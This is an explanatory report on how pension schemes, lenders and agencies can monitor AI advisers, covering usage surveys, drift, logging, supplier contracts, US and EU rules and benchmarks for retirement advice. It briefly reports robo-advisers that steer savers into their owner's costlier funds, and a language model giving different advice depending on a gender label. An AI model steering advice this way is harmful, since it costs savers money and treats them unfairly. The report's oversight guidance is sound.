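# Monitoring AI advisers for retirement savings, credit and other high-stakes allocations

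## What AI advisers do and why their advice is hard to check

An AI adviser is a system that recommends how to allocate money or another scarce resource, such as which portfolio a saver should hold, whether to approve a loan, or where to place someone in a housing queue. A person or an institution then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The institution, such as a pension scheme, lender or public agency, is responsible for the result regardless of who built the software. These systems are harder to oversee than most things an institution buys, mainly because nobody can look up whether a given piece of advice was right.

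### Three kinds of AI adviser

A scoring model takes facts about a person and returns a number, usually the estimated chance of some event. For example, a lender enters an applicant's income, debts and missed payments, and the model estimates a 4% chance that she will stop repaying within a year. The lender approves everyone below 6%. Staff chose that cutoff, so the recommendation depends on both the model and the lender's policy. A city housing office could similarly score applicants by their risk of becoming homeless and offer vacant flats in order of score.

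A rule-based robo-adviser turns a client's questionnaire answers into a portfolio. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the client reports her goals, time horizon and risk tolerance, and the system picks a mix of assets using portfolio theory, the mathematics of balancing expected return against risk. The system then monitors the market and restores the mix when price changes shift it. A 40-year-old saving for retirement who says she could tolerate a 20% fall might get 75% shares and 25% bonds. Under fixed rules, everyone who gives the same answers gets the same portfolio, but newer platforms also use machine learning, so the term "rule-based" fits them less well.

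A large language model (LLM) learns from a very large body of text and writes replies in ordinary language. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, studied the advice such a model gives savers. In one example, they took a question from a 23-year-old survey respondent, changed the details to those of a 22-year-old who earns $29,480 and has no savings, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The reply recommended building an emergency fund, paying off expensive debt, saving 15–30% of income, and investing in either a fund that tracks the whole market or one that adjusts its mix of investments as retirement approaches. A benefits office could use the same kind of model to read claim files and recommend which ones a caseworker should handle first.

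Predictability is the difference that matters most for oversight. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) points out that many of the older systems had a well-defined task and behaved predictably once in service, whereas firms can use general-purpose models for tasks nobody designed them for. Sheldon Mills chaired this review of AI for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator.

### How many people use AI advice, and for what

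Published figures for savers range from about one in six to four in five, probably mostly because the surveys questioned different groups and asked different things. The lowest figure comes from the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, which covers nearly all adults. The highest comes from the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, which covers only people aged 18 to 40 who own investments or are considering them. The figures in between come from a Gallup poll (results in Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, sample in Associated Press, 2026), the survey by Choukhmane and colleagues, a 23-country survey by the consultancy EY (2026), and a Lloyds Banking Group survey covered in FF News' *Brits Bank on Tech*.

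| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, April 2026 | 5,026 UK adults with a day-to-day bank account | Currently using an AI tool for at least one personal finance task | 16% |
| Gallup (Kemp), March–April 2026 | Those who had sought financial guidance in the past year, among 5,075 US adults | Seeking guidance from AI tools | 18% |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | About 950 US adults from an online panel | Using AI for financial "advice or information" in the past three months | 48% |
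| EY | Over 18,000 people in 23 countries | Using AI to support savings and investment decisions in the past six months | 49% |
| Lloyds, 2025 (FF News) | UK adults | Using AI to help manage money in the past 12 months | 56% |
| FCA, July 2026 | 666 UK adults aged 18–40 who own or would consider investments | Having used AI for help with investing | About 80% |

Several of these figures show less use of AI for financial advice than they first appear to. Gallup's 18% is a share of the three-quarters of Americans who sought guidance from any source, so it amounts to 13 or 14% of all adults. In EY's survey, 49% used AI to "support" decisions, but only 21% reported using AI agents for product recommendations. The Lloyds figure of 56% covers people who used AI to help manage their money, but ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation* reports it as the share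 who used AI for financial advice, which is a much narrower category. People who answer online panel surveys may also be more willing than most to try a chatbot.

None of the figures in the table measures how many people followed an AI's recommendation. The FCA's April survey comes closest. Among people using AI for personal finance, 72% had it explain or summarise information and 61% had it suggest what to do. The researchers also asked people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product what they did next. For shares and funds, 18% followed the suggestion and 78% compared it with other information (people could give more than one answer, and some did both). For credit cards, 25% followed it. Around a third of people shopping for pensions or investments used AI, which implies that about 6% of investment shoppers followed an AI suggestion. This is a rough estimate from self-reports,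 and I would guess it is low, because a suggestion can influence people who sincerely remember only comparing it with other information.

Attitudes are even weaker evidence of behaviour. In the FCA's July survey, 38% thought it fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output, but that figure does not show how many have done so. About half of US workers expect technology or AI to help manage their finances, according to the Employee Benefit Research Institute, or EBRI (2026). Ortiz's *Retirement Savers and AI Advice* reports that about one in five respondents to a 2024 US survey were interested in financial advice from AI.

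Counts of institutions using AI are broader and less informative. Mills cites a 2026 survey in which 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% were at a more advanced stage. ITPro reports around 75% for UK firms, from a parliamentary inquiry published in January 2026. A firm that uses AI only to write software counts as an adopter, and Mills finds that the most established uses are internal ones like this, although credit risk modelling is also prominent. The counts may also miss some AI advisers, since a lender with a twenty-year-old scoring model may not think of it as AI. They cover only finance, so they don't measure adoption by public agencies.

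### Why ordinary quality control falls short

Advice on retirement saving is hard to check because there is no known correct answer to compare it with, and its results take decades to appear. The 22-year-old in the example will not retire until 65, which is 43 years away. Loan outcomes are known much sooner, but a lender sees repayments only from the people it lent to, so it doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

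Even a known outcome is weak evidence of whether advice was good, because good advice can end badly by chance. Suppose shares beat cash by an average of 4 percentage points a year, and the annual gap has a standard deviation of 16 points. Over ten independent years, the average gap has a standard deviation of 16/√10, or about 5 points. It would therefore fall below zero in roughly one decade in five, and an adviser who had sensibly recommended shares would look wrong.

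Comparing two advisers by their returns is worse. Say one adviser's portfolios lag the other's by 1 point a year because of fees, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. After *n* years, the uncertainty in the average difference is 5/√*n*. It would take 100 years for the 1-point lag to reach twice that uncertainty, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. Adding more members to the comparison helps little, since they all hold much the same assets through the same years.

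So the institution has to judge the advice itself, and often there is no single right answer to compare it with. The reply to the 22-year-old recommended saving 15–30% of $29,480, or $4,422 to $8,844 a year, but added that even $50 to $200 a month was fine. Someone saving $600 a year and someone saving $8,844 could both claim to have followed it. Choukhmane and colleagues needed one figure for their simulation, so they took the midpoint of the percentage range and recorded $6,633. Their theoretical benchmark doesn't provide a single right answer either, because the best plan depends on the numbers chosen for how strongly a person dislikes risk and how heavily she discounts the future.

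The law deals with this through suitability, the requirement that a financial recommendation fit the client's goals, circumstances and willingness to take risk. This requirement can rule out bad advice more easily than it can identify the best advice. For a saver thirty years from retirement, 65% in shares and 75% in shares may both be suitable, but putting next year's house deposit into a single company's stock is not. Suitability depends on whether the recommendation fits the client when they receive it, so later market gains or losses do not by themselves change whether the advice was suitable.

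An institution that rents a language model may have little say over when the supplier changes or withdraws it, so a system that an inspector approved in January may have been changed or replaced by June. Mills counts more than 20 releases of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, between late 2025 and July 2026. Some designs also keep learning after they enter service, which he says makes them harder to test and audit.

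An AI adviser can repeat a mistake to far more people than a human adviser can. If a human adviser with 150 clients misremembers the yearly limit on tax-free pension contributions, at most 150 people hear the wrong figure. If an AI system serving a scheme with 40,000 members makes the same mistake, and one in ten members asks about contributions, 4,000 people hear it. Because the replies all contain the same error, none stands out, and a reviewer looking for unusual cases will miss them all. Mills adds that when many institutions rely on the same model, one failure can reach all of them at once.

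Human advisers also tend to repeat the same advice across clients. Feng and colleagues cite evidence from Canadian households that an adviser's own investment preferences explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' age, investment horizon or risk tolerance did. But these preferences vary between advisers, so their mistakes partly offset one another across a population. When everyone uses the same AI system, its mistakes don't offset in this way, though if someone notices a fault, one correction can fix the advice for every later client.

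### Validation, monitoring and drift

Validation means checking a system before its first use, and monitoring means checking it repeatedly while it is in use. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which applies to US banks, covers both in one chapter. According to the summary in FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, banks must generally validate a model before first use, with exceptions for urgent business needs if other controls are in place. For models bought from a supplier, they must also keep monitoring and document any customisation.

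The regulators excluded generative AI, including LLMs, from the guidance, but said that existing governance practices should inform the controls on it. The guidance can therefore cover a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that advises the same customers. The chatbot is less predictable, yet its operator has to design more of the monitoring from scratch.

Validation goes out of date because of drift, which is change over time in the applicants, in the system's behaviour, or in the relation between its scores and outcomes. A lender may have validated its model on salaried borrowers and find two years later that a third of applicants do gig work. A supplier's update may raise the recommended share of equities from 65% to 80% for an identical client. Even if the applicants and the model stay the same, interest rates may rise, so that borrowers with a score that used to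 mean a 4% default rate now default at a rate of 7%. The lender can detect a change in its applicants from their applications on the day they apply, but it can detect a change in default rates only from repayment records, after borrowers have had time to miss payments.

Drift after an update may improve a model's advice, but the institution has no evidence of that until it checks again. A changed answer is also not always a sign of drift. Mills notes that models may answer similar questions differently when the wording, context or settings vary, so a single odd reply does not show that the model has changed.

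### Four questions that need separate checks

People arguing over whether an AI adviser "works" often conflate four questions: whether its advice is correct, whether it is consistent, whether it is fair, and whose interest it serves. A system can do well on one and badly on another, and evidence on one is of little use for judging the rest.

Correctness is easiest to judge where facts or rules settle the matter, such as a contribution limit or whether a client may buy a product. Otherwise, the test is whether the advice falls within a defensible range. Advice is consistent if the same person gets materially the same recommendation when they ask again or reword the question. An institution can test consistency without knowing the right answer, which makes it easy to check. It is also easy to overvalue, because a system that gives everyone the same wrong contribution limit is still consistent.

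Advice is unfair when it differs between people in ways their circumstances do not justify. Choukhmane and colleagues found that the LLM recommended a lower share of equities in reply to questions written by women than to those written by men. They then randomly added labels such as "I am a man" to questions that did not reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the gap came from men and women writing different questions, and the rest came from the model giving different advice on the same question depending on the label. An institution would struggle to explain why the label alone should change the advice, even though a lower share of equities is not necessarily worse and may be better for a cautious saver.

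Conflicts of interest are the problem that other checks are most likely to miss. Feng and colleagues describe robo-advisers that favour funds issued by the company running the service, and business models in which payments from affiliates can bias recommendations in ways users cannot see. For example, a system might always recommend its owner's market-tracking fund at a fee of 0.8% a year when an equivalent fund charges 0.2%. It would give the same answer every time and treat men and women alike, and the fund might well pass as suitable. But a saver with £50,000 growing at 5% a year before fees would have about £140,000 after 25 years instead of £161,000.

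## Deciding what to monitor and who is responsible

Monitoring starts with a list of the AI systems an institution uses, because the institution can't check a system for faults, such as recommending an overpriced fund, if it doesn't know the system is in use.

### Listing the AI advisers in use

The list of what to monitor works better if it starts from decisions rather than software. Staff write down every decision that allocates money or places, such as who gets a loan or whose hardship claim goes first, and ask what produces the recommendation. A search for products labelled "AI" would miss a twenty-year-old scoring model, and could miss AI features inside products bought for another purpose. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a warning from the law firm Polsinelli that a supplier can add AI features or switch the underlying model under a contract that predates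 the change. For example, a call-centre package that a lender bought in 2022 to record calls might now suggest which repayment plan to offer.

Employees also bring in AI advisers. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece, asks whether institutions have an inventory that covers browser extensions and personal accounts. A caseworker who pastes a claim file into her own chatbot account and follows the answer is using an unlisted AI adviser. Checking purchase records and asking every supplier in writing should reveal most embedded features. Personal accounts are harder to find, and an amnesty probably works better than a ban because people hide their use of forbidden tools.

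In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework for assessing generative AI and AI agents (systems that take actions themselves). According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC has in mind an inventory that links each use to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fallback arrangements. It also suggests stating the permitted purpose in terms that someone can test. "Helps members plan for retirement" is too vague for that. A purpose such as "Recommends a contribution rate and a mix of the plan's own funds, and passes questions about divorce or ill health to a person" is testable, because a tester can ask about a divorce and check whether the question reaches a person.

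The OCC adds that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the output looks reasonable. This is strict but sensible, because nobody validated the system for that use and a good answer may have been luck.

### Ranking them, with two invented institutions

The worked examples from here on use two invented institutions, a pension scheme and a lender. The pension scheme is a US workplace retirement plan with 40,000 members. Its AI adviser, a language model rented through a supplier, makes 20,000 recommendations a year about how much to contribute and which of the plan's funds to hold. The lender is a small US bank that makes three-year personal loans averaging $10,000, and its scoring model handles 10,000 applications a month.

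An institution ranks its AI advisers by how many people a fault could reach, how much each person could lose, and whether anyone could undo the damage. Suppose an update leads the pension scheme's adviser to steer 2% of members into cash when they should hold a mix of shares and bonds, and staff take three months to notice. The adviser makes one recommendation to each of 5,000 members in that time, so 100 get the bad advice. If cash grows at 2% a year and the mix at 5%, a member who moves $50,000 is $1,500 worse off after one year and about $58,000 worse off after 20. The fault is fairly cheap to correct if the scheme finds it early, so the scheme has good reason to check often.

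Now suppose a fault in the lender's score leads it to wrongly refuse 1% of applicants, or 300 people, over three months. If each of them borrows $10,000 elsewhere at 20% instead of 12%, each pays about $1,400 more over three years, or roughly $420,000 in total. The lender could invite them to reapply, but many will have signed with another lender by then. It may never find the fault, since it doesn't see how refused applicants repay. Wrong approvals also harm borrowers, because a default stays on a borrower's credit record for years.

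Each institution also has a smaller system that a hurried inventory would probably have missed.

| Institution | AI adviser | Reach in a year | Possible loss per person | Can anyone undo it? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension scheme | Language-model adviser | 20,000 recommendations | $1,500 after one year, $58,000 after 20 | Mostly, if found early | Top |
| Pension scheme | Supplier's tool that puts hardship-withdrawal requests in order | 600 requests | Days or weeks without rent money | No | Middle |
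| Lender | Credit score | 120,000 applications | $1,400 in extra interest, or a default | Partly | Top |
| Lender | Call-centre feature that suggests repayment plans | 3,000 customers | A damaged credit record | Hardly | Middle |

The two smaller systems rank in the middle because their errors are hard to undo. Multiplying people by dollars would put them at the bottom, since 3,000 customers is a fortieth of 120,000 applications. The OCC's ranking factors include reversibility, autonomy and the sensitivity of the data. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC prescribes no scoring formula. Technical sophistication matters less. In an example from the OCC (2026), a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

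The OCC's sample rankings put "real-time credit decisioning" in the top tier of four and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, according to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). By that standard, the lender's score belongs in the top tier if it alone determines the outcome and in the second if a loan officer decides. The pension scheme ranks its adviser in the top tier even though members make the final choice, because a member who needs its help to understand funds is unlikely to catch its mistakes.

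The rank determines how often the institution tests a system and how much evidence it keeps. The institution needs to revisit the rank whenever the system's use changes. If the pension scheme let its adviser switch a member's funds without asking the member, the adviser would need tighter control, even if the model and its advice stayed the same.

### Naming an owner and a reviewer

Each AI adviser needs an owner, one person who is responsible for how it performs and who can switch it off. One test, from American Banker's piece, is whether the institution could give a regulator that person's name, rather than a committee's, without first making a phone call. Each adviser also needs a reviewer, who examines the owner's evidence and does not report to the owner. At the pension scheme, the head of member services could own the adviser, and a compliance officer who reports to the plan's governing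 committee could review it. At the lender, the head of consumer lending could own the score, and someone who reports to the chief risk officer could review it.

Separate reporting lines for the reviewer and the system's owner matter because an institution usually rewards the owner for volume and low costs. A reviewer whose pay depends on the owner therefore takes a personal risk by reporting that the system should stop.

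US bank regulators now put less weight on organisational independence than they did. Their 2011 guidance on models covered reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers in detail. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that under the 2026 replacement, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure. The change is partly justified, since an independent reviewer who doesn't understand language models is likely to approve flawed systems. But rigour is hard to judge from outside, while an auditor can quickly check a reporting line. The regulators still ask for "effective challenge", which they define as critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get changes made. A small scheme with nobody suitable can hire an outside reviewer, provided the owner neither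 picks nor pays them.

Staff who approve individual recommendations have a different job, and an institution can easily overstate what they do. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports the OCC's view that such a person needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change an output, and that merely clicking a button may not count as oversight. Capacity is the easiest to check. The lender's 10,000 monthly applications come to about 476 per working day, so two loan officers working seven hours each would have less than two minutes per application. Giving each application five minutes would take six officers. A lender with two could send them only the borderline cases, but it shouldn't then claim that a person reviews every decision.

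### What to log

The log should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct a recommendation and find out what happened next.

| Record | Pension scheme's entry | Lender's entry | What is impossible without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Age 52, $50,000 saved, paying in 6% | Income $48,000, debts $9,000, one missed payment | Running the same case again |
| Model version | Supplier's exact version label | Score version and the cutoff in force | Telling whether an update changed the advice |
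| Prompt | Full text sent to the model, with settings | Not applicable | Separating the effect of wording from a change in the model |
| Recommendation | Pay in 9%, hold 60% in shares | 7.1% chance of default, refuse | Comparing advice across people or dates |
| Final decision | Member chose 8% | Loan officer approved | Counting overrides |
| Outcome | Still paying 8% a year later | Repaid, or missed payments | Testing the advice against results |

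An override is a human decision that departs from the AI adviser's recommendation, such as the loan officer's approval in the table. Orrick notes that the 2026 bank guidance no longer discusses override analysis in detail, but a record of overrides is still worth keeping, because when a loan goes bad, the lender needs to know whether it was approved on the score or by an officer's override.

Logs tend to fail for ordinary reasons. The lender's database may overwrite an applicant's income when she updates it, so the stored inputs no longer match the ones the model scored. The pension scheme may save what the member typed but not the instructions and fund documents the software added before sending the text to the model. A change in those can alter the advice as much as a new model can. The final decision is also harder to record at the pension scheme than at the lender, because a member may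 get advice on Monday and change her contribution three weeks later in a different system, or never change it. To capture these decisions, the scheme can match payroll records to the log 60 days after each recommendation.

The pension scheme's 20,000 recommendations a year are cheap to store, since they take up only 400 megabytes at 20 kilobytes per conversation. Privacy is a larger concern, because the log holds details of people's pay, debts and health. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists prompts, outputs and logs among the new data that a bank may need to govern. Storing names apart from case facts is a sensible precaution, because a reviewer can then rerun a case without learning whose it was.

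The log has to last until the outcome appears. For a three-year loan, that means at least three years plus the time borrowers have to complain. Reuters reported in October 2026 that US regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit the decisions of AI agents (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

### Terms to write into supplier contracts

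Much of this depends on the supplier, so the institution should settle it before signing. The contract should require enough notice of changes for the institution to check them. If the pension scheme needs two weeks to test a new version and one week for review, and may then wait up to a month for its committee to meet, it needs about 51 days and should ask for 60. The contract should also specify that changes to the model, its instructions, its settings or the documents it draws on all require notice, because if it covers only "material" changes, the supplier gets to decide which ones are material.

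Version pinning means that the supplier keeps providing one fixed version of the model until the customer agrees to move. This prevents unannounced updates, but only temporarily, because suppliers withdraw old versions. Pinning can also preserve mistakes. For example, a model trained on last year's contribution limit will keep quoting it in January unless someone supplies the new figure. The instructions given to the model can still change, so the contract has to cover them separately.

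The institution also needs access to the logs and a right to test the system. It tests by submitting reference cases, which are fixed client or applicant profiles reused at every benchmark. The contract should allow automated bulk submissions, since a supplier's standard terms may forbid them. Ideally the supplier can't tell these cases from real ones, since it could otherwise treat them differently. The National Law Review's account of the OCC framework also includes rights to restrict or terminate use.

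A contract won't fully compensate the institution after a failure. According to American Banker's piece, suppliers cap their liability at 12 months of fees. Suppose the pension scheme pays $100,000 a year. The fault that cost 100 members $1,500 each would total $150,000 after only one year, and the supplier would owe at most two-thirds of that.

A small scheme may have no bargaining power over a large AI company, but it can still log every prompt and reply by routing requests through its own server. If the supplier won't give notice of model updates or let the scheme stay on a fixed version, the scheme can run a short set of reference cases every week and treat an unexplained shift in the answers as a possible update. If the supplier forbids even these tests, the scheme should look for another supplier, because it would have no way of knowing what it was offering its members.

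### What US bank regulators ask for

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, covers both validation and monitoring at banks. The Fed issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and it replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, on April 17, 2026. Banks scale their checks to a model's inherent risk, which depends on its complexity, assumptions and data, and to its materiality, which depends on how much business relies on it and for what purpose.

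Validation has three components. For the lender's score, evaluating conceptual soundness means checking whether the chosen facts and method are a sensible way to predict default. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with results, for example by checking whether borrowers with a 4% score defaulted about 4% of the time. Ongoing monitoring checks for drift. If results fall outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

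The agencies apply the same principles to models from suppliers. They accept that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methods, but still describe sound practice as understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and analysing its outcomes. A bank can analyse outcomes using its own records, so a supplier's secrecy is not a good reason to skip monitoring.

The guidance is not enforceable in itself. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they may act if managing models poorly leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. They also expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The invented lender is far smaller. Even if it approved every application, it would lend $1.2 billion a year and have less than $3.6 billion outstanding. According to Orrick, the old guidance set its threshold at $1 billion, so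 a lender of this size could easily have been part of its main audience. The agencies say smaller banks may still find the new version relevant if they have significant exposure to model risk, as a bank that uses one score for all its lending arguably does.

The definition of a model has also narrowed and now excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A robo-adviser built on portfolio theory would probably still count, but a plain table that turns questionnaire points into a fund choice might not, even though both could give a saver the same bad advice. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. An institution that inventoried only what regulators call models would leave gaps in its monitoring.

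### The exclusion of generative AI

The agencies said they left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving." The fuller argument is that the 2011 framework assumed predictable statistical models. The American Banker piece concedes that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful use of them. A second American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, and that the agencies did not necessarily mean these tools need no governance.

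The main objection is that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. The OCC itself expected the gap to matter. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) quotes it as saying that banks may expand their use of generative AI "for material financial decisions", while methods for validating such systems were still evolving. American Banker's first piece adds that examiners would ask about monitoring anyway, and they have since done so. In June 2026, Reuters reported in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and to show whether they had "kill switches".

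The exclusion is easier to justify by the guidance's wording than by its substance. Comparing predictions with outcomes doesn't translate neatly to a chatbot that gives open-ended advice, but keeping an inventory, arranging an independent challenge and watching for changes carry over easily, and the agencies could have said so in a page. Because the guidance isn't binding even for ordinary models, the exclusion probably did more to deprive banks of a template than to free them from a duty.

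Much of that template came from the OCC's November framework, which has sixteen components and refers to AI as "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for it. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights that the OCC recognizes validating such systems once may not be enough. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It covers only banks that the OCC supervises.

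In April the three agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, which would gather comments but make no rules. The FDIC has since published its own request, which mentions AI agents, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* says the request is about examinations of banks' IT systems, so it does not replace the one the agencies promised.

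### The retirement plan's continuing duty

None of that guidance applies to the pension scheme, because it isn't a bank. As a US workplace plan, it falls under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, which requires its fiduciaries, the people who run it, to act prudently and in the members' interest. *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015) began in 2007, when employees sued over investment funds that their plan had added in 1999 and 2002. They argued that the plan had offered expensive retail versions when cheaper, nearly identical ones were available. The lower courts threw out the claims about the 1999 funds because the law sets a six-year limit.

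The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with that reasoning. It held that a fiduciary has a continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones, separate from the duty to choose them carefully. A claim is in time if the fiduciary breached that continuing duty within the six years before the suit. The Court did not say how often or how thoroughly a fiduciary must review investments.

*Tibble* was about funds, but the Labor Department's Interpretive Bulletin 75-8 helps extend it to AI advisers. Under the bulletin, fiduciaries who appoint other fiduciaries should review their performance at reasonable intervals. A company that gives members investment advice for a fee will often be a fiduciary itself. Suppose the pension scheme chose its adviser carefully in 2026 and never reviewed it. A member who sued in 2034 would be too late to challenge the original choice, but she could argue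 that the scheme should have reviewed the adviser in 2030. The dated log and the reviewer's reports would be the scheme's best defence.

### The EU AI Act's duties on lenders

The EU AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. It does not list advice to retirement savers as high-risk. The Act would apply to the invented lender if that lender scored applicants in the EU.

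An institution that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must monitor the system in operation. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. That minimum is far too short for judging a three-year loan. A bank meets the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law, so in practice its existing supervisor will set much of the standard.

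The Act also requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on them, disregard their output and stop them. A lender that builds its own credit-scoring system is both provider and user, so it also has the provider's heavier duties, including technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the system after release.

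These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and moved the date for credit scoring and the other listed uses to December 2, 2027. Even then, the duties will generally apply to a private lender's score that is already in service only once its design changes significantly.

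## Benchmarking advice that has no single right answer

The usual tool for monitoring an AI adviser is a benchmark, in which the institution gives the adviser its reference cases at intervals and grades the replies the same way each time. A duty to monitor doesn't specify what to grade the replies against, and for retirement advice that is the hard part. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that Taha Choukhmane of MIT, who helped simulate the effects of AI advice, sees no clear benchmarks for such advice yet.

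### Four yardsticks for one recommendation

Suppose a member of the invented pension scheme is 60, earns $80,000 and has $600,000 saved. She asks how much she can contribute this year and how to invest her savings. The adviser replies that she can contribute up to $32,500 and should hold 60% in shares.

The first part breaks a hard rule, which is a requirement that every answer must meet, whatever one's view of the best advice. In 2026 US workers can put up to $24,500 of their own pay into a workplace plan. Those aged 50 and over can add $8,000, or $11,250 if they are 60 to 63 and their plan allows it. Assuming this plan does, her limit is $35,750, and the adviser has given her the figure for a 55-year-old. Other hard rules might require the adviser to recommend only the plan's own funds, quote their fees correctly and pass questions about divorce to a person.

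Two competent graders will nearly always agree on whether a reply broke a hard rule, so these rules give the benchmark its most reliable score. But they miss a lot of bad advice. An adviser could follow every rule and still tell every 25-year-old to keep everything in cash. The answer key also needs regular updates, because the limits usually change each January and an outdated key will mark correct replies as wrong.

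A life-cycle model can judge the 60%. This is an economic model that works out how much someone should save and how much risk to take at each age, given her pay, likely returns and lifespan. In a simplified version, the best share to hold in equities is

*share* = (*m* / *γs*²) × (1 + *H*/*W*)

where *m* is the average return on shares above that on cash, *s* is the standard deviation of that gap, *γ* measures how strongly she dislikes risk, *W* is her savings, and *H* is the present value of her future pay and Social Security, which the formula treats as being as safe as bonds. Take *m* as 4% and *s* as 16%, and suppose *H* is also $600,000. With *γ* at 5.3, the formula gives 59%, almost exactly what the adviser recommended. With *γ* at 8 it gives 39%, and with *γ* at 3 it gives more than 100%, so she should hold nothing but shares.

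The scheme can't observe *γ*, so the model is more useful for predictions that hold across a wide range of values. For example, it predicts that people should take less risk as they near retirement, and that someone with savings shouldn't halve her spending when she loses her job.

Qualified advisers can consider things the formula leaves out, such as how the member reacted to the last market fall. If five of them review her file and recommend 40%, 50%, 50%, 55% and 70%, the AI adviser's 60% is within their range. But advisers are expensive, they disagree, and they can share their profession's bad habits.

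The simplest benchmark is the plan's default, often a target-date fund, which moves from shares to bonds as a chosen retirement year approaches. Five years before retirement, such a fund might hold 50% in shares and charge 0.1% a year. Comparing the advice with the default shows whether the adviser does better than leaving members alone. Closeness to the default is not a good measure of quality, because an adviser that always recommended it would score perfectly without improving on it. The fund also takes account only of age, so advice that departs from it may well be right. The scheme could let the adviser's recommended allocation to shares differ from the fund's by up to 15 percentage points without explanation, and beyond that require the adviser to name a fact about the member that justifies the difference.

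It makes sense to count only hard-rule breaches as failures and to record the other three comparisons as distances. A reply 30 points outside the advisers' range deserves review but may still be the best advice in the file.

### A life-cycle benchmark at full scale

Choukhmane and colleagues have applied the life-cycle benchmark most thoroughly. They asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages each to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They removed answers that were vague or seemed to be written by AI, which left messages from 952 people.

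They then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. For each person in each year, the program drew the messages of a respondent with a similar age, income and job status, replaced the respondent's figures with the simulated person's, and sent the edited messages to GPT-5.2. A smaller model converted the reply into dollar amounts. The program then applied random pay changes, job losses and market returns, and moved on to the next year.

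Simulated people who followed the advice acted more in line with the broad principles of life-cycle theory than respondents actually did. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, whereas virtually all the simulated people had passed that mark by age 30. A third of respondents owned no shares, while nearly all the simulated people owned some. The simulated people held an average of around 65% in equities, and that share declined after about age 45. Much of the difference comes from following the advice every year for decades. A single round of advice would raise respondents' average equity share by only about 5 percentage points, compared with as much as 40 in the full simulation.

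The advice adjusted poorly to shocks. When a simulated person lost her job, her income fell by roughly half, and GPT-5.2's advice was to cut spending by about as much, even if she had plenty of savings. In the life-cycle model, spending barely falls. GPT-5.2's advice also let portfolios drift. If a rising market took someone from 60% to 65% in shares, the next year's advice typically left her near 65%, because it covered where to put new savings but not what to do with existing ones. Real households offset about half of such drift, according to an earlier study.

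Some of the other departures are easier to defend. More than 98% of recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule of thumb, although the researchers' model implies faster spending. The saving advice fits that model only if people care slightly more about next year's spending than this year's. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 may in effect set high saving targets because people tend to fall short of them, and their model omits the wish to leave money to children. The job-loss advice has no similar justification. Most replies mentioned keeping cash available, usually as an emergency fund, and losing a job is the main emergency the fund is for.

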